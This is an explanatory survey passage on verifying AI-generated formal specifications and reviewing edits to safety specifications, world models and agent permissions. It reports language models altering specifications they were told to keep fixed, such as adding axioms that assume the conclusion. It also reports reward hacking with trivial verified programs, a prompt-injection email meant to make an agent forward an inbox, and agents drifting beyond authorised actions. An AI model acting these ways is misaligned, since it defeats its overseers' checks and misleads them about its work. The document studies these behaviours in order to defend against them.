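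*DafnyCert* (2026) describes a related check that succeeds only if a specification allows at most one output for each input. This check would help with many programs. The paper cites earlier work that found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, and each bug let an incorrect program pass verification. But a safety specification is usually meant to allow more than one output. For example, the robot's speed rule permits four speeds near people, and a rule that permitted only one would be useless.

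Another benchmark, CLEVER, requires a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a human-written one. Such a proof is conclusive about the two formal versions, but whether they capture the task still depends on the human author having understood it.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, instead test specifications on examples. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, and asked models to specify them in Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. Each specification must say which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus so that it could run most specifications as ordinary programs, and tested each one in four ways:

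| Test | Right response | A wrong response means the specification is |
|---|---|---|
| valid input | accept | too strict about inputs |
| invalid input | reject | too loose about inputs |
| correct output | accept | too strict about outputs |
| incorrect output | reject | too loose about outputs |

In one example, a program must find the first position of 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. Counting from zero, the answer is 1. A specification that only requires the chosen position to contain 20 would also accept 3.

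Many of the tests come from "hacks", inputs that competitors devise to break one another's programs after they have passed the official tests. Each problem has more than 200 tests on average, and a specification must pass all of them. With a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. Newer models have replaced the three leaders, so current scores are probably higher.

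The specifications were often too loose. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had covered only valid inputs and correct outputs. Misunderstanding the problem doesn't explain most of its failures. Agarwal and colleagues asked it to write Python programs for 187 problems it had specified incorrectly, and it solved 153 of them.

*SpecGuardBench* (2026) has more recent results on a similar task, in which coding agents write programs that check software against an English specification. None of the four agents tested, which included ones based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, wrote a faithful checking program for more than 63% of the 291 tasks. False alarms came from checks that were stricter than the specification.

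### Comparing independent attempts

A team without tests or a trusted reference could ask a model to formalize the same description many times and choose the most common meaning. This fails when the model tends to repeat the same mistake. Dai and colleagues give the example of a task to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is no such position. Of 30 attempts by Qwen3.6-Flash, eight shared the same wrong meaning and only five were correct. The wrong version always permits the answer −1, even when such a position exists.

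Dai and colleagues check a model's specification by having the model write it in two unfamiliar languages. A program collects several attempts at the specification in ordinary logic and cuts them into fragments. It turns the fragments into the vocabulary of two new languages, choosing the cuts so that every attempt has a different structure in each language. Dai and colleagues call such languages *contrapuntal*, after music in which independent melodies fit together. The model then formalizes the informal description separately in each language. Each new term abbreviates a pattern in ordinary logic, so an SMT solver can compare the results, and the method accepts a specification only if the solver proves them equivalent.

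Dai and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash on two sets of programming tasks. The method increased the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one set and 42.9% on the other, compared with the best alternative. To measure how well the accepted specifications caught bugs, they counted only those that allowed the known correct answers. These rejected 98.6% of faulty programs on the first set and 96.2% on the second, compared with 92.8% and 78.3% for the best alternative.

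The method treats a proof that two formal versions are equivalent as evidence that they capture what was intended. This evidence is stronger than a simple vote because the model is less likely to make the same mistake in both languages, though it still could, especially if the description is misleading. Disagreement between the versions can also be useful, and in a case study it revealed that a task's description was ambiguous.

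### Language models as judges

Asking a language model whether a specification matches a description is much easier than any of these methods, but less reliable. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge 191 of its own specifications that had failed at least one test, it marked 49 (about 26%) as correct.

LeanScorer has a similar weakness. It nearly always detected when two statements were about different things, but it missed 42% of the small changes in meaning. This is a problem for safety specifications because a small edit, such as changing a 3 to an 8, is more likely to go unnoticed than one that replaces the speed rule with a fact about odd numbers.

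Both results concern judging whether a formal statement matches its English description. Comparing two formal versions may be easier for a model, but a solver or proof assistant can often answer that question definitively. The model could suggest a proof or a witness for another program to check.

### Checking that a proof still proves the original statement

A model asked to prove a statement may return a file that Lean accepts but that doesn't prove the statement. The file might use "sorry", assume the result as a new axiom, or change a definition. For example, a model asked to prove that a robot keeps to its speed limit near people could make the task trivial by redefining "near" as a distance of less than zero.

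Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, looks for such changes. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, used it to grade AI attempts at 68 open mathematical problems. Comparator takes a trusted copy of the statement and the model's submission, compiles each in isolation, and accepts the submission only if it meets four conditions:

- The submitted statement is identical to the trusted one.
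- Every definition that the statement depends on is identical too.
- The proof uses only permitted axioms, which for this benchmark were Lean's three standard ones.
- Lean's kernel accepts the whole proof when it checks it again from the beginning.

Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the software that isolates the submission. They also have to check that the trusted statement is the right one. *From Proof Construction to Independent Checking* (2026) describes how Comparator checked a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, along with a more general version. Comparator can confirm that the proof is of the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but mathematicians have to confirm that this statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

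SafeVerify is an older, independent tool for the same purpose. It extends an earlier program that only rechecked proofs by also comparing them with the target statement, according to *OEIS Open* (2026). *h1* (2026) uses SafeVerify partly because it also accepts a proof that the statement is false, which is useful for open problems.

In *AXLE*, Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026) compared SafeVerify and Comparator with their own checker, also called AXLE, on 1,000 real requests. The median time was about one second for AXLE, ten for SafeVerify and 96 for Comparator. AXLE gave the same verdict as Comparator in all 938 cases that Comparator finished. It disagreed with SafeVerify in seven of 999 cases, all because SafeVerify rejected the internal names of private helper definitions. AXLE is faster because it doesn't recheck everything with the kernel, so it can accept a carefully constructed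 fake proof. Xin and colleagues found no such fakes among the requests.

Comparator and SafeVerify are even stricter than definitional equality because they compare statements without simplifying them first, so they would reject the harmless rewording of the robot's rule. This strictness makes sense for a submitted proof, because its author has no reason to change the statement. To check an edit, a team could make "the old rule holds if and only if the new rule does" the trusted statement and ask the editor, human or AI, to prove it. Comparator could then check the proof.

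Dafny's users need similar protection, because a model often returns a whole program, including its specification. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks that every original condition on the program's inputs and outputs is still present. This check alone would miss an added condition that excluded difficult inputs, or a change to the meaning of a term, so a language model also reviews each file for tricks such as rewriting a definition so that it is always true. *DafnyPro* (2026) uses a stricter test for tasks where the model should only add hints for the verifier. It removes the hints and checks that the rest matches the original program exactly.

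### How often models alter specifications

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether language models change a formal translation after being told to keep it fixed. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems in English, each with premises and a conclusion. The model first translated the problem into Lean, then wrote a proof under the instruction to leave the translation unchanged. They compared the translations from the two stages and ran every problem three times.

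| Model | Runs with added axioms, first set of problems | Runs with added axioms, second set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73 of 609 | 34 of 300 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 609 | 1 of 300 |

GPT-5 added axioms in about 12% of runs. Kim and colleagues excluded two cases with faulty problems and classified the other 105. In 59 of them, GPT-5 had assumed the conclusion it was supposed to prove. In others, it had added common knowledge that the premises left out, which is easier to defend but still changes the problem. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failing to find a proof without them.

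DeepSeek-R1 made its mistakes in the original translation, so comparing the two stages couldn't reveal them, and its low rate doesn't mean that its formal versions were more faithful. In one problem, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. The language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge also missed this mistake.

When the models wrote the translation and the proof together, Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic cheating. The models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof, even when the instructions hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. Both models date from 2025, and the problems are short logic exercises, so the rates may be quite different for current models working on large specifications.

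The requests that Xin and colleagues studied can't fill this gap. AXLE and Comparator both rejected 880 of the 938 comparable requests, but Xin and colleagues don't report how many of those involved an altered statement and how many only had a failed proof.

Models can also exploit a weak specification without changing it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) trained a model to write Dafny programs by rewarding it when the verifier accepted them. The model's average reward on the tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum, but some of the gain came from trivial solutions. The model returned a constant when the specification required almost nothing, and it called a helper function when the task included one that already computed the answer.

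Tan later added a penalty for altering a specification or bypassing the verifier. He had to remove the tasks with weak specifications, and only 1,149 of the 2,334 available Dafny tasks passed his filter for faithful, non-trivial specifications. Comparing each specification before and after the model's work would not have revealed the weak ones, because the model had not changed them.

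## Reviewing edits to a guaranteed-safe AI system

A guaranteed-safe AI system depends on more than the text of its specification, so a team needs a procedure that matches each kind of edit with the right check and flags risky edits for a person.

### A procedure for each edit

Suppose an engineer or an AI agent proposes an edit to the household robot's files. The team could review it in seven steps:

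1. Save exact copies of the old and new versions, with every file, library, data value and tool they depend on.
2. List which parts differ: the safety specification, the world model, shared definitions, the risk threshold or the verifier.
3. Choose the relation that should hold between the old and new versions of each part.
4. Run the checks in both directions.
5. Treat "unknown" as "changed".
6. Show a person witnesses for any difference that could make the system less safe, including every rule that has become looser or incomparable.
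7. Compare the new version with a fixed baseline as well.

The list in step 2 should come from the saved copies, not from the author's description. Authors often call an edit a refactoring when it changes behaviour, and language models sometimes alter a specification they were told to leave alone.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) considers a similar problem, in which a user gives an AI agent permission to act and the agent then changes. One policy it discusses ties the permission to a hash, a short code computed from the agent's entire state, so that any change cancels the permission, including many harmless ones. Tying the permission only to the agent's list of tools misses changes to its memory, its instructions or the software that supervises it. With equivalence checks, a team can keep the strict hash and reduce false alarms by checking whether each detected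 change matters.

Some dependencies change without anyone editing the team's files. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a tool may begin forwarding data to an outside service while keeping the same name and accepting the same inputs. It suggests writing an explicit description of what each tool may read, send and change. Someone must update this description whenever the tool changes. The robot's motor software could cause the same problem if a new release responded differently to the same command.

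The setting can change too. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that moves from testing code to releasing it. Its actions then have more serious consequences, even though none of its components has changed. If a family lends its robot to a hospital, the files stay the same, but the world model's assumptions about floors and people may no longer hold. The team should therefore record the intended setting as one of the dependencies.

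The relation in step 3 depends on the part.

| Part that changed | What to compare | Results that need only a light review |
|---|---|---|
| Safety specification | permitted behaviours, ignoring the world model | equivalent or stricter |
| World model | possible behaviours, for every controller | equivalent or wider |
| Shared definition | every rule and model that uses it | each passes its own test |
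| Risk threshold | the two numbers | same or lower |
| Verifier | which proofs each version accepts | none |

The safe direction in which to change a specification is the opposite of the safe direction for a world model, and reviewers can easily mix them up. If an edit changes several parts of the system, each part has to pass review separately.

An edit to the verifier always needs a full review, because a new version with a soundness bug could certify a dangerous controller even if nothing else changed. The team can run the new verifier on old proofs and on controllers it knows to be unsafe, but these tests can miss such a bug. Zhang and Zhang recommend that changes to the enforcement software go through a channel outside the agent's control, and that the system block actions by default if that software stops working properly.

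### Edits that can only remove controllers

The light reviews in the table rest on a short proof. Let W be the world model and let B(c, W) be the set of behaviours that can occur when controller c runs in it. Let S be the set of behaviours that the safety specification accepts. A controller is permitted if all its possible behaviours are acceptable:

Permitted(S, W) = { c : B(c, W) ⊆ S }

Suppose an edit replaces S with a stricter specification S′, so S′ ⊆ S, and replaces W with a wider model W′, so B(c, W) ⊆ B(c, W′) for every controller c. Take any controller c that the new version permits. Then

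B(c, W) ⊆ B(c, W′) ⊆ S′ ⊆ S

Suppose the new version permits a controller c. Every behavior c can produce under W is also possible under W′, because W′ is wider. Every behavior c can produce under W′ satisfies S′, because the new version permits c, and any behavior that satisfies S′ also satisfies S, because S′ is stricter. The old version therefore permitted c as well, so the edit may have removed controllers from the permitted set but can't have added any.

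Suppose someone is always near the robot, and each controller is identified by the highest speed it commands. Slippery floors can make the robot move faster than its controller commands.

| Rule | Extra speed from slipping | Permitted controllers |
|---|---|---|
| v ≤ 3 | up to 1 | 0, 1 and 2 |
| v ≤ 2 | up to 1 | 0 and 1 |
| v ≤ 3 | up to 2 | 0 and 1 |
| v ≤ 2 | up to 2 | 0 |

The proof also works for rules about probability. Let h(c, S, W) be the highest probability, over all the distributions in the world model, that controller c breaks the specification. The controller is permitted if this is at most p. A stricter specification or a wider model can only raise h. If the edit also lowers the threshold from p to p′, any controller that passes afterwards satisfies

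h(c, S, W) ≤ h(c, S′, W′) ≤ p′ ≤ p

so it passed before the edit too. In both cases, the edit must not give the controller any new actions.

These edits still need some review. An edit may rule out the controller already in service, which the team must then replace before adopting the new version. If the new specification is contradictory, it permits no working controller. Even a restriction that looks sensible can do harm. For example, a robot limited to speed 2 may take too long to bring a phone to someone who has fallen. At a minimum, the team should confirm that a useful controller remains.

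The proof doesn't cover an edit that makes the specification stricter but the world model narrower. If the rule becomes v ≤ 2 and the new model assumes that floors are never slippery, the permitted controllers are 0, 1 and 2, as they were at the start, but their safety now depends on floors not being slippery.

### Why comparing permitted controllers isn't enough

A safety review meant to keep dangerous controllers out needs to do more than compare the permitted controllers before and after each edit, because two edits can pass this comparison and still leave the robot more dangerous.

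Suppose the rule is "if near, then v ≤ 3", and the robot's motor can't exceed speed 3 whatever the controller commands. The world model includes this cap, so the rule permits every controller, even one that always commands speed 10. An engineer then relaxes the limit near people to 7. Later, the team fits a faster motor and raises the cap in the world model to 7.

| Stage | Limit near people | Motor's top speed | Permitted controllers | Fastest the robot can pass a person |
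|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 3 | all | 3 |
| After the edit to the rule | 7 | 3 | all | 3 |
| After the edit to the motor's cap | 7 | 7 | all | 7 |

Neither edit changes which controllers are permitted. Comparing the final version with the original doesn't help either, because both permit every controller. But the controller that always commands speed 10 has a valid proof and may now pass people at speed 7.

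The order of the edits matters. If the team had raised the motor's cap first, the old rule would have excluded every controller that could pass people faster than 3. Relaxing the rule would then have allowed those controllers, and the comparison would have flagged that edit.

Comparing the two rules directly catches the edit to the rule in either order. Of the robot's 22 states, the old rule accepts 15 and the new one accepts 19. In the four extra states, a person is near and the robot is moving at speeds 4 to 7. This comparison must ignore the world model, because if it assumed that v ≤ 3, the two rules would appear equivalent. The reviewer has to ignore it too. Given the witness "near, v = 7", the reviewer should decide whether speed 7 would be acceptable near a person if the robot could reach it, and should not approve it just because the motor can't go that fast.

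The edit to the motor's cap widens the world model, so it qualifies for a light review. This is reasonable, since the edit accurately describes the new motor. The team could also check the states that are both possible and acceptable. There are eight at the start, still eight after the edit to the rule, and 16 after the edit to the cap. This check would show the new danger, but only after someone had approved the looser rule.

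Direct comparison will sometimes flag a loosening that never matters, as it would if the robot kept its slow motor permanently. This leads to one unnecessary review, which seems acceptable if it means reviewers don't have to predict every later change to the hardware.

### Small changes that add up

A team may want to accept small changes to a world model automatically, since engineers revise their estimates all the time. Suppose it accepts any edit that changes a controller's probability of harm by at most 0.01. If p₀ is the original probability and p₁₀ the probability after ten such edits, then

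|p₁₀ − p₀| ≤ |p₁ − p₀| + |p₂ − p₁| + ... + |p₁₀ − p₉| ≤ 10 × 0.01 = 0.1

The total change may be as large as 0.1. A controller that starts with a 0.09 probability of harm could therefore reach 0.19, nearly twice the robot's limit of 0.10, even though no single edit looked important. The team wouldn't notice if it relied on the tolerance instead of running the verifier again.

The sum is only an upper bound, because some edits may cancel others out. Comparing the latest version with a fixed baseline measures the actual total change. The team might accept an edit automatically only if it changes the probability by at most 0.01 from the last version and by at most 0.02 from the baseline. The second condition limits the total change, but without the first, a single edit could still move the probability from 0.02 below the baseline to 0.02 above it.

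Edits that loosen a rule can add up. For example, four approved edits could each raise the speed limit near people by 1, taking it from 3 to 7. After any number of equivalent or stricter edits, however, the specification still permits nothing that the first version didn't.

Zhang and Zhang build a fixed baseline into their design for AI agents. When a user grants a permission, the system records a ceiling that only the user can move. Below the ceiling, the agent's permissions may shrink freely but can grow only if the agent meets conditions set in advance. The system may give an agent with a good safety record more permissions, up to the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent can't exceed the ceiling, provided that the monitor detects every protected action and correctly limits its effects. They haven't yet tested the design, and they acknowledge that choosing the ceiling is hard,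 because a high one offers little protection and a low one keeps interrupting useful work.

A team that maintains a robot can treat its baseline similarly. An ordinary edit should never change the baseline, and replacing it should require a full review of the specification.

Permissions that nobody reconsiders are common among AI agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory between tasks, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority. The survey found many mechanisms for granting and checking permissions, but almost none for withdrawing them or letting them expire. An agent can also exceed its authority without any edit. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tasks in which every step looks reasonable but the agent ends up doing more than anyone authorised.

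### Amazon's check for new access

The closest thing to this procedure in everyday use is a check on access policies at AWS. *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) announced a tool that uses Zelkova, the solver-based program for AWS policies, to detect when an edited policy is more permissive than the previous version. AWS suggested that security teams automatically approve policies that pass the checks and spend their time reviewing the rest.

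In one example, a policy lets users start and stop only virtual servers tagged with their own name. A new version leaves out the tag condition, so users could also control other people's servers, and the check returns "FAIL".

AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes how to run the check whenever a developer proposes a change. If the new policy fails, the system posts the result as a comment on the proposal, so people can see it before deciding whether to merge. The check in this example compares the new policy with a fixed reference policy instead of the last version. Such a reference typically allows a broad range of actions and then denies a few dangerous ones. This one forbids handing certain sensitive roles to other services, since doing so could let a developer gain an administrator's powers. Any edit that allows this fails, however small.

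According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, the check also fails in the rare cases where the tool can't decide whether a policy grants new access, so it treats "unknown" as "changed". The tool identifies the responsible statements one at a time, but the documentation doesn't mention the tool giving a sample request, so a reviewer may still have to work out what each statement newly allows.

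The check considers only the policies it receives, so it may miss facts that affect what an edit does, such as whether an account belongs to a particular organisation. It also flags only added access, so an edit that removes access passes even if an important application stops working. Teams have to choose to use the check, which AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes as an optional step when someone edits a policy in the web console. AWS charges for each check.

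### Permissions for AI agents

AWS now also uses its policy language Cedar to control AI agents, through a service announced in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, March 2026). The agent's tool calls pass through a gateway, which blocks any call that the Cedar rules don't permit. The rules are separate from the agent's code, so a language model that has been tricked or has made a mistake can't override them.

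AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example of an edit that looks stricter but is looser. An agent may apply a bulk discount to orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition products. The editor adds a condition to the exception, so it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. This narrows the exception, so the agent can now also discount limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items. Cedar's comparison tool reports that the discount rules are "more permissive" and that the refund rules are equivalent.

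The service analyses the whole set of rules when a team attaches them to the gateway, and rejects them if it finds certain errors, such as conflicting rules. AWS describes the comparison between versions as part of an open-source command-line tool, so a team that wants to compare every edit probably has to add that to its own process.

Cedar also judges each call separately. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that this makes it less suitable for rules about the order of an agent's actions. A rule such as "send the report only after someone has reviewed it" needs another program to record the review.

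*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies a one-way check while an agent is working. A language model writes the agent's initial permissions from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. An SMT solver compares each update with the current permissions. If the update allows nothing new, it takes effect automatically. If it allows anything new, it needs approval, even if it also removes some permissions.

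In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a particular email, and at first the agent may only search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent messages and post the summary on Slack, a chat service. The language model proposes permissions to read messages and post on Slack, which need approval because they are new. It later limits the Slack posts to one recipient, and this change takes effect automatically. One of the messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If this fools the language model into proposing permission to send emails, the solver will flag the update.

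Shi and colleagues tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, with GPT-4o as the agent. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence. The initial permissions alone reduced this to 2.5%. When the permissions could be updated, the rate was 1.0% if every new permission was approved automatically and 0% if a person reviewed them. Only 6% of updates needed approval. Most of the protection came from choosing narrow permissions at the start. In the runs with automatic approval, the comparison with the last version blocked nothing, so those results are weak evidence for its value.

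Comparing single calls isn't enough when permissions can be used up. In an example from *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), an agent has two single-use permissions, the first on its list for deleting file B and the second for deleting file A. The system always uses the first permission that fits. The agent can delete A and then B. An editor then widens the first permission to cover either file. Deleting A now uses up the widened permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B, so the agent can no longer finish its task. But it can delete A twice, since both permissions cover A. The edit looks looser when the team compares single calls, but the two versions are incomparable over sequences because each allows one that the other forbids.

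Shivakumar and colleagues deal with this by looking for a simulation between the old and new permissions that also tracks how many uses remain. They tested their method on 51 edits they wrote themselves. It certified all 21 edits that preserved every sequence the agent could perform before, and none of the other 30. They caution that these edits aren't a representative sample of real maintenance.

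Their method checks the opposite direction from Amazon's. It ensures that the agent can still do its old work, but doesn't prevent it from doing something new. In one application, an agent may send a report once. Raising the limit to two passes the check because it preserves all the old workflows, even though it also allows a second send. A team that wants to keep an agent both useful and safe has to check both directions.

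### What is still only planned

None of these systems compares two versions of a world model, although research tools can compare small probabilistic models. The closest plans for a complete system come from ARIA's programme.

| Task | Status |
|---|---|
| Checking an edited access policy for new access | in use at AWS |
| Comparing two versions of an agent's Cedar rules | available as an open-source tool |
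| Checking changes to an agent's permissions as it works | research prototype |
| Certifying edits to limited-use permissions | research prototype |
| Version control for world models and safety specifications | planned by ARIA |

In February 2025, Dalrymple's programme offered £14.2 million to teams to build its software and user interfaces. Besides version control, the plans included counterexamples for failed proofs and a way for people to revise specifications in response. In May 2026, Ammann still described these as goals. She wanted a system that keeps abandoned branches as a record of how a specification developed, and tools that help people audit specifications by showing edge cases and hidden assumptions. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

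The hardest part may be the world models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research aim and notes that they "remain challenging to construct".

### Objections to relying on these checks

A faithful copy of a bad specification will pass an equivalence check. The check is still useful because once people have reviewed one version carefully, they don't have to start again after each harmless edit. But mistakes in the original become more serious, since each approved edit carries them forward.

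*AutoCedar* gives some evidence of where such mistakes arise. Its language model proposes access rules, and a verifier accepts them only if they match a plan that has already been reviewed. The results matched independently prepared reference policies in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the rules directly. In the runs that finished, every mismatch came from an error in the plan that the verifier checked against.

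A more fundamental objection is that the world may be too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by an appropriate amount. They also argue that an AI system that can carry out elaborate and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. Finally, they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

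The argument from dangerous AI systems seems the weakest of these. Even if a system can predict the world, people may not be able to write down its knowledge in a form they can check. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret, which is one reason their world models return sets of possibilities. A wide set is safer but may permit few controllers.

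*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) raises a related problem with the world models that AI systems now learn from data. These models are good at predicting what usually happens, but they often leave out the assumptions and operating limits behind a safety claim. A model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility without representing what would happen if the robot's own sensors got worse. Comparing two such models could miss a change to a limit recorded in a separate document. Retraining can also change every parameter in a neural network, and few of the checks for explicit models would then apply.

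Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the system while it runs for signs that the world model is wrong. If the monitor detects any, a simpler backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state, because just switching off a system such as a moving car would be dangerous. They also suggest approving a controller only for a limited time, after which the system stops unless the team verifies the controller again. For the household robot, the monitor might detect that a wet floor adds 2 to the robot's speed when the model allows for only 1. The backup controller would stop the robot, and the team would widen the model to allow for the larger increase, which can't make any previously rejected controller pass verification.

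This makes it easy to correct a model that is too optimistic, but correcting one that is too pessimistic means narrowing it, which takes evidence and a full review. Over time, a team's model may become so cautious that hardly any controller passes. The team could then feel strong pressure to narrow it all at once, and such an edit is hard to review well.

Finally, reviewers may have too much to do. Dalrymple originally planned for people to audit every patch. AWS warns that relying mainly on human approval can lead to "approval fatigue", and its staff describe manual policy reviews as slow. Automatic checks should reduce the load, but it is uncertain by how much. Only 6% of the updates in Shi and colleagues' tests needed approval. In Vatsa and colleagues' collection of altered policies, 372 of 546 pairs, or 68%, were looser, incomparable or unknown. If AI agents proposed 1,000 edits a week,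 reviewers would have to examine 60 at the lower rate and about 680 at the higher one. Neither figure comes from edits to a safety specification, so a team would have to measure its own rate.

Shi and colleagues let users approve new permissions automatically for particular tools, such as those that only read trusted local data. This would save time, but each exception loosens the rules, so somebody should review it and include it in the baseline comparison.

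When reviewers fall behind, the safest policy is to keep the old version in service until they catch up. Waiting is less risky than it sounds because many urgent safety fixes make a rule stricter or a world model wider, so they need only a light review. Fixes that have to allow something new, such as letting the robot move faster to get out of someone's way, need more than a light review.
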